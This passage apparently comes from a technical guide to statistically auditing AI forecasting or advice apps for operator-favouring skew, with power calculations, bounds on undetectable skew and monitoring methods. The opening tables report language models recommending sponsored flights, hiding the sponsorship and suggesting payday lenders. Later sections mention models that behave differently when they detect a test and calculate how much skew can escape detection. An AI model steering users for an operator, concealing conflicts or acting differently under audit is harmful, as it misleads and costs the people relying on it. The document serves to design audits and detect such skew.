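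| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up unasked | Hid the sponsorship when it did | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% | 0–1% |

The paper's text and table differ on how often Claude brings up the sponsored flight. The text gives 28% for poorer users and 50% for richer ones, while the table gives 56% to 90%. The average above comes from the table.

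The favoritism was in the emphasis, and the researchers found no false statements about fares or flight times. When Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored flight, it described that flight more positively than the user's own choice about 96% of the time, while Claude almost never did. On average, models left out the price in 21% of such answers and the sponsorship in 65%. In a separate test with math problems, every model solved the problem, but Grok also advertised a sponsored study service in 47% of answers, Claude in 25%, and GPT-5.1 in none.

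Across all the models, users with signs of wealth got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for poorer users. Rewording the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference. Telling the model to act only in the customer's interest lowered the rate for many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Stating the size of the commission had a less consistent effect than stating the user's wealth. An auditor who varies only how much the operator stands to gain could therefore miss a large response to the instruction itself.

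### Why a hundred trials were enough

The main experiments always include a sponsor, so they don't show exactly how much sponsorship changed the models' choices. Suppose a model with no sponsor would choose the costlier flight 5% of the time. Detecting a rise to Claude's 28% would take about 30 trials with a sponsor and 30 without. Detecting a rise to Grok's 83% would take only a handful, because the effect is more than twice as large as the noise in a single trial. In the exposure test on returns, by contrast, a skew of 3 basis points is 1.5% of the noise.

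Detecting a smaller effect would take far more trials, about 1,230 in each condition for a rise from 50% to 55% and about 31,000 for a rise from 50% to 51%. With 100 trials, the margin of error around a rate of 50% is plus or minus 10 percentage points.

Rare behavior takes just as much data to detect. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) tested whether pressure from eager investors could make seven models endorse investments they had warned against. The models did so in 0.27% of cases. At that rate, 100 trials would contain no reversals about three times out of four, and an auditor would need about 1,100 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

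None of these rates converts into basis points. Wu and colleagues also explicitly instructed their models to favor the sponsor, so the results show how models respond when told what the operator wants, and a forecasting app might contain no such instruction. An auditor looking for a small skew should ask for numerical forecasts and compare them directly, since a choice between two options discards most of the information about a small shift.

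### What staged queries can miss

A paired query can detect only a skew that responds to the auditor's change. If the brokerage's software adds 5 × *p* to the forecast after the model produces it, querying the model directly won't reveal the skew. Querying the app may not help either if the software takes *p* from the firm's trading records and ignores what the user types. Language models also sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently.

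The material a model reads can also skew its forecasts in the operator's favor. A brokerage might supply its own analysts' reports, with a buy rating on every stock it wants to sell. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) provides a way to test for this, using 8,868 analyst reports that can be shown to a model with the original rating, a fake rating or no rating. An auditor can use this method only if she can edit what the app retrieves.

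A paired test with fixed documents might miss part of an operator's skew, and Asaad and colleagues' experiment suggests how much. In one version, the assigned role also influenced which passages the model retrieved from each report. When every role read the same passages, 69% of the effect remained on average, though only 44% remained in one of the twelve models. If 69% of an operator's skew remained, the test would find about 2.1 of 3 basis points and need about twice as many pairs.

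If the operator cooperates, the auditor can rerun real customer questions through a copy of the whole system, changing only the recorded position. The copy has to include the original documents and any later adjustments to the forecast. She should first rerun the questions with nothing changed to check that the copy reproduces what customers saw.

### Checking live forecasts against returns

Comparing forecasts with each other cannot replace testing them against returns, because returns are the only reference that does not come from another forecaster or from a staged question. The test against returns covers every route by which a skew could reach customers, including routes the auditor did not think to vary. It can also reveal a skew that the operator and the benchmark share.

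Detecting a live skew takes longer, but pooling makes it practical for an app with 500 stocks. A skew of 3 basis points takes about 40 trading days to detect if the operator buys half of the stocks and sells the other half, and the market affects both halves equally. If the operator takes the same side of every stock on a given day, the test takes the 16 months calculated earlier.

The auditor can therefore start with paired queries and a benchmark while the returns accumulate. If the paired queries show no skew but the live forecasts keep missing in the operator's favor, she should look for something the queries didn't cover, such as a later adjustment or a slanted document. She should also consider innocent explanations, such as traders who know more than the model. If the paired queries show a skew of 3 and a short record of returns shows nothing significant, the two results are consistent.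 A month of returns on one stock has about a 6% chance of flagging a skew that small, barely more than the 5% chance of flagging an honest operator.

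## How much skew a forecaster who knows the test can keep

An operator that knows how the auditor will test it can choose a skew small enough to pass most of the time. The auditor can't stop it from trying, but she can calculate the largest skew that would probably pass and how much it would cost customers, then look for data that would lower both.

### The undetectable band

The undetectable band is the range of skews that an audit would probably miss. The chance of a flag rises smoothly from 5% for an honest operator toward 100% as the skew grows, so an auditor who quotes a limit for the band must also state the chance of detection at that limit. With one stock and one year of forecasts, the exposure test flags a skew of 4.6 basis points 10% of the time, a skew of 20.7 basis points 50% of the time, and a skew of 31.3 basis points 80% of the time. A skew of 4.6 basis points therefore adds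 only five percentage points to the operator's risk of being flagged.

These are the skews, in basis points, that four different audits catch with each probability:

| Audit | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stock, one year | 4.6 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 41.4 |
| One stock, ten years | 1.4 | 6.6 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| 500 stocks, one year | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| One stock, one year, with a benchmark forecaster | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

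The third row assumes that the operator takes the same side of every stock and that a correlation of 0.01 remains after the auditor removes market and sector movements. The fourth assumes independent daily disagreements with a standard deviation of 20 basis points, and it covers only the part of the skew that the benchmark doesn't share.

### A limit on every test

A better test on the same errors would barely narrow the band. Let α be the probability that a test flags an honest operator and β the probability that it fails to flag a skewed one. The test flags the skewed operator with probability 1 − β, so its flag rates for the two operators differ by 1 − α − β. This difference can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of the two operators' data, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions.

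Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, use this fact to study radio messages hidden in noise. Their method also works for forecasts:

1. Suppose signed misses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, with a mean of 0 for the honest operator and *b* for the skewed one. The relative entropy between the two distributions, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart, is *b*² / (2σ²) for one miss.
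2. Relative entropies of independent observations add up, so *n* misses give *nb*² / (2σ²).
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the relative entropy, which is *b*√*n* / (2σ).

Therefore, for any test,

α + β ≥ 1 − *b*√*n* / (2σ)

With a skew of 5 basis points and one year of data, the false accusation rate and the miss rate must add up to at least 0.80. A test that accuses 5% of honest operators must therefore miss at least 75% of operators with this skew. The exposure test misses 89%. If the errors are normally distributed, the Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that no other test of the same errors with the same false accusation rate catches more.

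The limit applies to a machine-learning classifier too, as long as it uses only the forecast errors and the operator's positions. The auditor can avoid the limit by using information that the errors don't contain, such as a benchmark or paired queries. For a given standard deviation, the normal distribution is the hardest case for her. If surprises follow the Student distribution used earlier, the best test lowers the 31.3 in the table to about 22.

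### How the total grows

At the 80% edge of the band, the skew per forecast is 2.487 × σ / √*n*. An audit four times as long halves it. But the operator has also published four times as many forecasts, so the total amount of hidden skew doubles:

| Length of audit | Skew per forecast (basis points) | Total over all forecasts (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 31.3 | 7,900 |
| 4 years | 15.7 | 15,800 |
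| 16 years | 7.8 | 31,600 |

These figures assume a steady skew. If an operator watched its own record and varied the skew in response, the detection probabilities would no longer apply, but it would still pass only if its signed misses added up to no more than 1.645 × σ × √*n*. That sum is the total skew plus the total of the surprises, and the surprises average zero whatever the operator does, because it can't foresee them. An operator that always passes therefore can't keep more total skew than the threshold on average, which is 20.7 basis points per forecast in a one-year audit and 6.6 in a ten-year one. An auditor who doesn't announce when the audit will end makes even that much hard to keep, because the record then has to pass on every day she might stop.

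### What customers can lose unseen

The total skew grows without limit, but a customer's total loss does not. By the earlier formula she loses *b*² / (2*g*σ²) a day, or *nb*² / (2*g*σ²) over the whole audit. At the 80% edge, *nb*² equals 6.18σ², so both the length of the audit and the volatility of the stock cancel:

total hidden loss = 6.18 / (2*g*)

At *g* = 5, the total loss is 62% of her wealth, adding up the daily losses without compounding. Over 39 years, a loss of this size results from the 5 basis point skew, which costs her 1.6% a year. Losing that much in one year is unrealistic, because she would have to respond to a skew of 31.3 basis points by adding a position worth 157% of her wealth.

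The loss is much smaller if the operator is afraid of being caught. An operator that accepts at most a 50% chance of detection can cost her 27% of her wealth in total, and one that accepts at most a 10% chance can cost her 1.3%.

Auditing more stocks reduces each customer's total hidden loss, but auditing one stock for longer does not. If the auditor pools *N* independent series and each customer follows a different one, each customer's hidden loss is 6.18 / (2*gN*). With 500 series, that is 0.12% of her wealth, or $12 on $10,000. If a correlation of 0.01 remains between the series, the 500 are equivalent to about 83 independent ones, and the loss rises to 0.74%. Customers who follow several stocks lose more because the losses add up, and someone who followed all 500 independent series would again lose 62%.

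### Square root laws in steganography and covert communication

A similar limit applies in steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside innocent-looking files such as photographs. Its square root law holds that a message stays about equally hard to detect if its length grows with the square root of the number of pixels. In the version proved in 2007, a good enough detector can approach certainty if the message grows faster than this. If the message grows more slowly and the sender spreads it evenly, every detector ends up close to guessing.

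The proof assumes that the parts of an image are independent and alike, but the parts of real photographs are not. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) therefore tested the law on two large sets of photographs with modern methods of hiding and detection. The law still appeared to hold, though a slightly higher limit, √*N* × log *N* for an image with *N* pixels, may describe modern methods better.

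Bash and colleagues proved a square root law for radio. A sender transmits over a noisy channel while a warden listens for any transmission. In *n* uses of the channel, the sender can get about √*n* bits through while the warden does little better than guess. If the message length grows faster than √*n*, either the warden becomes nearly certain of the transmission or the receiver can't decode the message reliably. *Limits of Low-Probability-of-Detection Communication over a Discrete Memoryless Channel*, by Wang, Wornell and Zheng, extended the law to a broad class of channels.

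The comparison with forecast skew is less exact than the shared √*n* suggests. The sender and receiver have a secret key that determines whether the signal is positive or negative at each moment. Without the key, the warden can detect only slightly more power than usual in the channel. The signal's strength therefore has to shrink only as *n* to the power −1/4, more slowly than the skew does. The √*n* comes from the number of bits sent, which depends on the square of the signal's strength. An auditor with the operator's trading records is like a warden with the key.

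An operator cannot perfectly hide a skew from an auditor who knows its positions, because the operator wants forecasts that lean toward those positions on average, and the auditor measures that average. This differs from hiding messages in photographs. Someone who knew the exact statistical properties of untouched photographs could hide messages without leaving any statistical trace, and, as Vlasov explains, the hidden payload could then grow in proportion to the size of the image.

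### Auditing without the operator's positions

Suppose the auditor has no trading records and the operator changes sides unpredictably from day to day. The skew then averages out across days, and its only effect on the errors is to raise their variance slightly, from σ² to σ² + *b*².

An estimate of the variance from *n* days has a standard error of about σ² × √(2/*n*). For 80% power, *b*² has to be 2.487 times as large as that, which gives

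*b* = σ × √(2.487 × √(2/*n*))

Over ten years (2,520 days), the minimum detectable skew is about 53 basis points for an auditor without the positions, compared with 9.9 for one who has them. Without the positions, the minimum shrinks only as *n* to the power −1/4, where *n* is the number of days, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four. Extending the audit to 40 years lowers the minimum to 37 basis points without the positions and 5.0 with them.

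Bash and colleagues' bound for a signal of unknown sign shows that no other test of the forecast errors would do much better. For a 5 basis point skew over ten years, any such test's false-positive and false-negative rates must add up to at least 0.989, compared with 1 for guessing. The best test that uses the positions lowers the sum to 0.53.

Even the figure of 53 is correct only if the auditor knows the stock's true volatility. A skew of that size raises the standard deviation of the errors from 200 to 207, and an honest operator forecasting a slightly more volatile stock would produce the same errors. The auditor's uncertainty about volatility therefore limits how small a skew she can detect, and more data of this kind can't lower that limit. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about radio, where a sender can exploit an observer's ignorance of the actual noise level. In this situation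 the operator can hide the skew almost perfectly, and the total skew could grow in proportion to the number of forecasts. The Mincer-Zarnowitz test doesn't help, because it can't distinguish a skew from honest exaggeration.

Trading records would therefore help a ten-year audit of one stock more than another century of forecasts would. Even rough guesses about the operator's positions are useful. An auditor who guesses the operator's side correctly on 60% of days can detect a skew of about 50 basis points without knowing the volatility exactly. The detectable skew falls to 20 basis points if she is right on 75% of days, and to 11 if she is right on 95%.

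### Skew aimed at a few users

An operator that tailors its forecasts to each user could skew them only for the customers whose trades matter most to it. Suppose an app has 10,000 users and skews the forecasts it shows to ten of them. The auditor compares each user's forecasts with the average forecast other users saw for the same stock on the same evening, so the stock's actual return cancels out. She counts a difference as positive if it favors the operator's interest in that user and negative if it goes against it. She then divides each user's average difference by its standard error to get a score. An unaffected user's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

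If she averages all 10,000 scores, the ten affected ones barely change the average, and each would have to shift by 25 standard errors to give the test 80% power. If she tests every user separately with a Bonferroni correction, the threshold for each is 4.42 standard errors, and a shift of about 3.4 gives her an 80% chance of flagging at least one of the ten. With a year of daily forecasts that vary by 10 basis points from one answer to the next, those shifts correspond to a skew of 15.7 basis points for the pooled test and 2.1 for the separate tests.

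The better method depends on how many users the skew affects. These are the shifts needed, in standard errors per affected user:

| Affected users out of 10,000 | Pooled average | Individual tests with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 249 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 25 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The auditor usually doesn't know which row applies. David Donoho and Jiashun Jin addressed this problem in 2004 with a method called higher criticism, after an idea of the statistician John Tukey. It looks for an excess of moderately unusual scores, even if none of them is extreme enough to be convincing alone:

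1. She converts each user's score into a one-sided p-value.
2. For a cutoff *t*, she counts the share of the *N* users with p-values below *t*. If the operator is honest, this share should be close to *t*, with a standard error of √(*t*(1 − *t*) / *N*).
3. She divides the excess over *t* by this standard error, repeats the calculation for many cutoffs and takes the largest result.
4. She compares it with results from simulated honest data, because the largest of many such excesses is often above 2 by chance.

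Suppose 100 users have forecasts shifted by 2 standard errors. About ten of 10,000 unaffected users would have p-values below 0.001. With the skew, the auditor would find about 24 such users, an excess of 4.3 standard errors, while the pooled score would be only 2 standard errors above zero.

Donoho and Jin proved that, as the number of users grows, higher criticism detects a rare shift in normal data whenever any test can, and the auditor doesn't have to specify how many users are affected or how strongly. It helps most when the affected group is of intermediate size. When ten users in 10,000 are affected, looking for the single most extreme user works about as well in theory. Higher criticism shows only that some users' forecasts are skewed, so the auditor still has to find out whose.

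All these methods need users' scores to be comparable. If users' phrasing habits created lasting differences in their scores with a standard deviation of just 1 basis point, the individual tests would flag about 93 users of an honest app. The auditor should treat flagged users as leads, then check them with paired queries.

### Advisers that the public never fully finds out

The auditor has trading records, but the public usually judges an adviser only by whether its advice turns out well. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) models an adviser with private information who can profit from misleading announcements. Because the private information is noisy, even an honest adviser is sometimes wrong, so a bad call doesn't prove dishonesty. Opportunists can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

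Noise in an adviser's information makes lying harder to detect. Suppose the public thinks an adviser is equally likely to be honest or a liar who always announces the opposite of what he believes. If his information were perfect, one wrong call would expose him. If it is right only 60% of the time, one wrong call lowers the probability that he is honest from 50% to 40%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 57 announcements on average. If the suspected liar misleads the public only half the time, it takes about 225. Halving the distortion roughly quadruples the number of announcements needed, as in the exposure test.

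This is consistent with the auditor's formula, because a constant skew will eventually push the average signed miss above any threshold, even though the public never becomes completely certain. But customers who rely on reputation alone may follow an adviser for years before they have good reason to stop.

Benabou and Laroque conclude that when honesty is hard to verify, regulators may need to restrict insiders' trading. Such a rule limits the operator's financial exposure rather than its forecasts. A brokerage that couldn't trade a stock while publishing forecasts of it would have less to gain from skewing them, however large a skew could go undetected.

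Making traders disclose their trades to the public is a weaker remedy. Gelsomini's *Public Disclosure by 'Small' Traders* models a trader whose orders are too small for the market to notice. Unlike earlier models, it doesn't assume that the trader is honest with some probability. Once the market pays attention to the disclosures, the trader can use a disclosed purchase to mislead it, much like a false announcement. The US short-swing rule makes company officers and directors give up profits from reversing a trade within six months. In the model, this rule stops traders without information from misleading the market, but it can also discourage trades that would have made prices more accurate. An auditor still needs the trading records because she uses them to test the forecasts, not to predict the price.

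### Forecasters who pass without knowing anything

A test may also be too easy to pass. Calibration, a common standard for probability forecasts, requires that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Roughly, the forecaster tracks its past errors and randomizes between neighboring probabilities so that no forecast stays too high or too low for long.

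Alvaro Sandroni extended this in 2003 from calibration to essentially any test on a finite record. Suppose a test passes an informed forecaster at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the data. Then for every process, a forecaster who reports that process's true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time. The minimax theorem of game theory implies that a single randomized strategy also passes at least 95% of the time against every process, so a forecaster can use it without knowing the true process.

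Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni found a similar obstacle for contracts in 2007. As Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) restate it in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, if experts can't gather new information, every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang get a better result when experts can learn. In the contract they study, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome it considers least likely and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

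For example, one of two outcomes might have a 75% chance without anyone knowing which. An expert is paid to name an outcome and owes a penalty if it occurs. The expert can run a pilot study that identifies the likelier outcome 75% of the time, and naming the other outcome cuts the chance of owing the penalty from 50% to 37.5%. If the payment is $45 and the penalty $100, the expert expects to gain $7.50 before the cost of the study, while a charlatan who considers the outcomes equally likely expects to lose $5. A charlatan who is confident about which outcome is likelier, rightly or wrongly, would still accept. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter every charlatan.

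These theorems don't show that a skew can escape the exposure test. A forecaster who knows nothing can pass that test by predicting zero every day, and should pass, because those forecasts don't favor the operator. But passing doesn't show that the forecasts are worth following. The theorems also assume that the test accepts the truth under every possible process. An auditor who can rule some processes out, for example by assuming a limit on volatility, can better tell forecasters apart.

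### When correct averages still favor the operator

Informed forecasters are a bigger concern, because they can pass a calibration test and still steer customers. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) calculates the limits of this steering for an expert who knows the true probabilities and profits from what a decision-maker does. The decision-maker trusts the forecasts as long as they stay calibrated. Jain and Perchet found that the expert can blend different honest forecasts into one vaguer forecast, provided that it equals their average. In one of their examples, honest forecasts alternate between an 80% and a 20% chance of rain. An expert who announces 60% and 40% instead can pass, but one who announces 100% and 0% fails.

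The same thing can happen with return forecasts. Suppose the honest expectation is 16 basis points on half the days and 4 on the rest, and customers buy whenever the forecast at least covers their trading cost of 10. With honest forecasts, they buy only on the good days and make 6 basis points after costs, or an average of 3 across all days. If the app shows 10 every day, the forecasts are still right on average, but customers also buy on the bad days. Their average gain falls to zero, and a brokerage selling them the stock sells twice as much.

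The exposure test cannot detect the skew in this example with any amount of data, because the average error is zero and so, by definition, is *b*. Jain and Perchet show that a customer who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as with any single fixed action. But always buying and never buying both earn zero here, so their result guarantees the customer no profit.

Knowledge makes this kind of steering more profitable. Jain and Perchet show that an uninformed expert can also stay calibrated, but it generally can't guarantee as high a payoff because it can't tell which days to blend. The brokerage with the best model may therefore have the most to gain from vague forecasts.

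### Testing forecasters against each other

A second forecaster makes many of these tricks harder. Al-Najjar and Weinstein studied tests that compare two experts, one of whom knows the true process. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), they found that either the test identifies the informed expert or the uninformed expert's forecasts are close to the informed expert's. Both outcomes help an auditor. If the operator's forecasts stay close to those of an informed, independent benchmark, they have little room for skew.

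Feinberg and Stewart proposed a cross-calibration test, which checks each expert's forecasts separately for every combination of forecasts the experts make. In the example above, a good benchmark would forecast 16 basis points on some days and 4 on others, while the app always forecast 10. The app's forecasts would be 6 basis points too low on the first group of days and 6 too high on the second. Detecting that pattern takes about 27 years of returns for one stock, or about 14 trading days for 500 stocks with independent errors.

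According to *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017), a true expert is guaranteed to pass the cross-calibration test whatever the other experts do. If an informed expert takes part, a charlatan can pass only under a set of processes that is "topologically 'small'". Such processes are rare in a mathematical sense but may still be likely in a real market. The guarantees also assume an unlimited record. If the benchmark forecaster knows no more than the operator reveals, or gains from the same trades, the auditor can't use the benchmark to tell the good days from the bad.

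## Running the audit and reporting what it can rule out

Once an auditor has chosen a target skew and a test, she can run the audit in five steps:

1. Obtain every forecast as customers saw it, with the time it appeared and the operator's position at that time.
2. Write down the target skew, the test and the length of the audit before looking at any errors.
3. Simulate the audit to see how often it would catch a skew of the target size.
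4. Run the test as planned.
5. Report how large a skew the data still allow, even if the test found nothing.

### Records and a written plan

The log of forecasts has to be complete. If an operator deleted the 1% of its forecasts that missed furthest in its favor, its average miss would fall by 5.4 basis points, enough to hide a 5-basis-point skew. The auditor can prevent this by recording the forecasts as they appear, or by having the operator send a copy to a third party every evening.

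The position records need accurate times too. Suppose the operator changes sides on one day in 20 and the records show each change a day late. The recorded exposure then has the wrong sign on 5% of days. This shrinks the estimated skew by 10%, so the auditor needs 23% more data.

The written plan should cover every choice that could change the result, such as how she will remove market movements, which conditions she will test, and which days she will exclude. She should give a dated copy to someone outside the audit. She can still use forecast errors from before the audit period to estimate volatility and correlations.

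### Simulating the power

The sample-size formula handles one complication at a time, but real forecast errors have heavy tails, shared shocks and turbulent stretches all at once. Simulation handles them together. The basic method, as *Simulating the Power of Statistical Tests* (2021) describes it, is to generate data that contain the effect, run the test, repeat, and count the significant results. According to *SimEngine* (2024), which presents a software package for such work, the hardest part is often generating data with realistic correlations. An auditor can avoid most of that difficulty by reusing real errors:

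1. She arranges past forecast errors in a table with one row per day and one column per stock, and removes market and sector movements as planned.
2. She estimates any skew already in these errors and takes it out.
3. She picks a random day, copies its row and the rows that follow it, up to a fixed block length, and keeps adding blocks until she has as many days as the planned audit.
4. She attaches the operator's exposures in their original order.
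5. She subtracts 3 × *p* from each error, which adds a skew of 3 basis points.
6. She runs the planned test and records whether it flags the operator.
7. She repeats steps 3 to 6 thousands of times.

The power is the share of runs that end in a flag. With 5,000 runs, an estimated power of 80% has a margin of error of about one percentage point. She then repeats the simulation without step 5 to find the false accusation rate. If that rate is well above 5%, she has to fix the test before doing anything else. If the power is too low, she lengthens the simulated audit and tries again.

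Copying whole rows preserves the correlations between stocks, so she doesn't have to estimate them. Copying blocks of consecutive days preserves dependence over time, but only if the blocks are long enough. For 20-day forecasts published daily by an operator that stays on one side, blocks of 20 days reproduce only two thirds of the true variance of the average, so the simulation would make the audit look more powerful than it is. Blocks of 100 days reproduce 93% of the variance.

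The second step matters because a real skew can look like a shared shock. Ferman (2026), in *On the Use of Design-Based Simulations*, studied simulations that keep the observed outcomes and reshuffle which groups received a treatment. When the treatment works, its effect stays in the outcomes and looks like correlation between errors. He found that removing the estimated effect before reshuffling, or using data from before the treatment, can solve this problem.

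In a test of 500 stocks against returns, leaving in a skew of 3 basis points raises the variance of the daily average by only 2%. In a test against a benchmark forecaster, where the noise is a tenth as large, leaving the same skew in would nearly triple the variance if the operator switched all its positions together, and the auditor would plan an audit almost three times as long as necessary.

Ferman also warns that a reassuring simulation means little when the data contain few independent groups. A year of past errors holds only four separate blocks of 60 days. Resampling them 5,000 times adds no information, so no simulated audit can include a crash that isn't in the record.

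### Checking that the test can find anything

Adding a known skew also reveals tests that can't work. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, used this approach on rules that decide whether a trading strategy is good enough to adopt. He had planned to compare portfolios directly, but a power calculation showed this would take about 37 years of data. Instead, he added artificial profits to some of 40 simulated strategies and counted how often the rules found those strategies. The simulated strategies' shared market movements came from real Chinese fund returns.

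At first the rules rejected every strategy, including ones with a true signal four standard errors from zero. He had applied them to total returns, and the market's movements were about three times as large as the movements specific to each strategy. After he subtracted the market's return, the rules adopted a strategy with a true signal in 98% of runs at that strength. Without the artificial signals, the first result would have looked like a lack of good strategies.

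An auditor who forgets to remove market movements could make the same mistake. With 500 stocks, a correlation of 0.25 and one year of data, her test would detect a one-sided operator's 3 basis point skew only 12% of the time. The test would appear suitably cautious because nearly every operator would pass.

### An audit that checked its own predictions

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) compares predicted power with observed power in a different kind of AI audit, which checks whether test questions have leaked into a language model's training data. If they have, a high test score may reflect memory. The auditor rates each question, for example by how well the model predicts its text, and compares the average rating with the average for questions the model has never seen.

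Their formula has the same structure as the one for stocks:

questions needed = 6.18 / (share of questions seen × gap)²

The gap is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. If the model has seen 20% of the questions and the gap is 2.8, the auditor needs about 20 questions.

In a first round, they measured the gap on one part of the data and predicted power on another. The predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in observed power across six combinations of model and text source. They were less accurate when power was between 20% and 90%, the range that matters most, with average errors of 6 to 25 percentage points. The seen and unseen texts came from different sources, and a classifier could easily tell them apart from the text alone. Differences in content may therefore explain some of the apparent memory.

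They then split each text source at random, trained models on one half and used the formula to choose sample sizes. The formula failed in all nine combinations that passed their validity checks. They also tried choosing sample sizes by simulating the actual test on resampled scores, and confirming the choice on data they had set aside:

| | Formula | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Target power | 80% | 80% |
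| Combinations tested | 9 | 8 |
| Observed power | 1–74% | 78.5–92% |
| Sample chosen, relative to the estimated need | 54–86% | 100–200% |

In the ninth combination, the simulation never reached 80% power, so it produced no recommended sample size. The formula had given a sample size of 22 questions, which had 1% power.

Shihab and colleagues suspect two causes but didn't separate them. The formula often recommended a few dozen questions or fewer, too few for averages to be close to normally distributed. Their test also flagged clean models less often than its nominal 5%, which lowered its power. In an earlier trial, the simulation was too cautious and recommended no sample size, even though the 190 questions recommended by the formula gave 99% power.

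An audit of stock returns uses far more data, so the normal approximation should work better. The warning applies more directly to small audits, such as those with 35 paired queries or 15 changes of side compared with a benchmark. In large audits, the more likely mistake is counting dependent observations as independent. Shihab and colleagues guard against this by treating all of a model's answers to one question as a single observation.

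### A worked example

Suppose the auditor wants 80% power to detect a skew of 3 basis points in an app that covers 500 stocks. The operator takes the same side of every stock on a given day. She starts with the basic formula and adds one complication at a time:

| Assumption | Trading days needed |
|---|---|
| 27,500 independent forecasts, 500 a day | 55 |
| Errors on the same day have a correlation of 0.01 | 329 |
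| Overlapping forecasts double the variance of the average | 658 |
| She tests 100 conditions and corrects for all of them | 1,818 |

The audit has grown from less than three months to 7.2 years. Starting from the last row, she can see what each possible improvement would save if she made only that change:

| Change | Trading days needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,818 | 7.2 |
| Cover 1,000 stocks instead of 500 | 1,668 | 6.6 |
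| Test only the operator's own exposure | 658 | 2.6 |
| Lower the remaining correlation to 0.002 | 606 | 2.4 |

She should cut the number of conditions first. This shortens the audit almost as much as the best alternative and has no drawback, as long as she names the operator's exposure as the main condition before seeing the results. Next, she should reduce the correlation, though this may be impossible if the stocks all belong to one industry. With both changes, the audit takes 220 days. Adding stocks helps least, as the pooling formula implies.

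The overlap is harder to avoid. If each forecast covers two days, dropping every second forecast would remove the overlap but also half her data, and she would still need about 658 days to test one condition.

If she has good reasons to test all 100 conditions, she can shorten the audit somewhat by setting the threshold from her simulation. She records the largest of the 100 results in each run without a skew, then sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of these maximums exceed. When the conditions are related, this threshold is lower than the one from the usual correction. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls from 3.29 standard errors to about 3.05, and the audit takes about 1,600 days. Komiyama, Nakagawa and colleagues (2021) developed a related resampling method, described in *Controlling False Discovery Rates under Cross-Sectional Correlations*, that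 limits the share of false findings among many correlated financial series.

### Looking at results as they arrive

These calculations assume that the auditor tests the errors once, at the end. If she runs the same 5% test every month for a year and stops at the first significant result, she will accuse about 18% of honest operators. If she runs it every day, she will accuse about 35%, and if she keeps testing indefinitely, she will eventually accuse all of them.

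A test martingale lets her check as often as she likes. She starts with an imaginary $1 and bets each day that the forecasts will miss in the operator's favor. If the operator is honest, the bets are fair and she neither gains nor loses on average. She accuses the operator if she reaches $20. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that her chance of ever reaching $20 against an honest operator is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, she could stop at $20 and make an average profit from fair bets. Statisticians call the amount she holds an e-value.

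For normally distributed errors, a suitable bet multiplies her money each day by

exp(*b* × *x* / *s*² − *b*² / (2*s*²))

Here *x* is the day's average signed miss, *s* is its standard deviation and *b* is the skew she is betting on. In the example with 500 stocks and no overlap, *s* is about 22 basis points. If she bets on a skew of 3 basis points, a day with an average miss of 25 basis points in the operator's favor multiplies her money by 1.16, and a day with an equal miss in the other direction multiplies it by 0.85.

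If the true skew is *b*, then *x* averages *b*, and the logarithm of her money grows by an average of *b*² / (2*s*²) a day. She needs it to reach log 20, which is about 3.0, so the expected time is

3.0 / (*b*² / (2*s*²)) = 6.0 × *s*² / *b*²

For a single stock, *s* is σ, and the expected time is 6.0 × σ² / *b*². Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, prove a general version of this formula for strict significance levels and show that no other bet of the kind they study does better.

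The 6.0 is an average, while the 6.18 for a single test is the time needed for 80% power, so the two aren't directly comparable. In the 500-stock example, monitoring takes an average of 319 days to detect the skew. Half of the audits detect it within 241 days and 80% within 458, but one in ten takes more than about 640. The single test has 80% power at 329 days. Monitoring therefore takes longer to reach 80% detection when the skew is exactly the target size, but it can stop much sooner if the skew is large.

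### Betting on the wrong skew

The auditor doesn't know the true skew when she chooses her bet. If she bets on *r* times the true skew, the expected time is 1 / (2*r* − *r*²) times the best possible. Betting on half or on one and a half times the true skew adds a third to the wait. These are the expected times in trading days for the same 500 stocks:

| True skew (basis points) | Betting on 3 | Betting on the true skew |
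|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 29 |
| 5 | 137 | 115 |
| 3 | 319 | 319 |
| 2 | 957 | 718 |
| 1.5 | No finite average | 1,276 |

If the true skew is only 1 basis point, a bet on 3 basis points loses money on average, and in about 63% of audits she would never reach $20. Betting on the smallest skew she cares about is safer, because betting too small only delays reaching $20.

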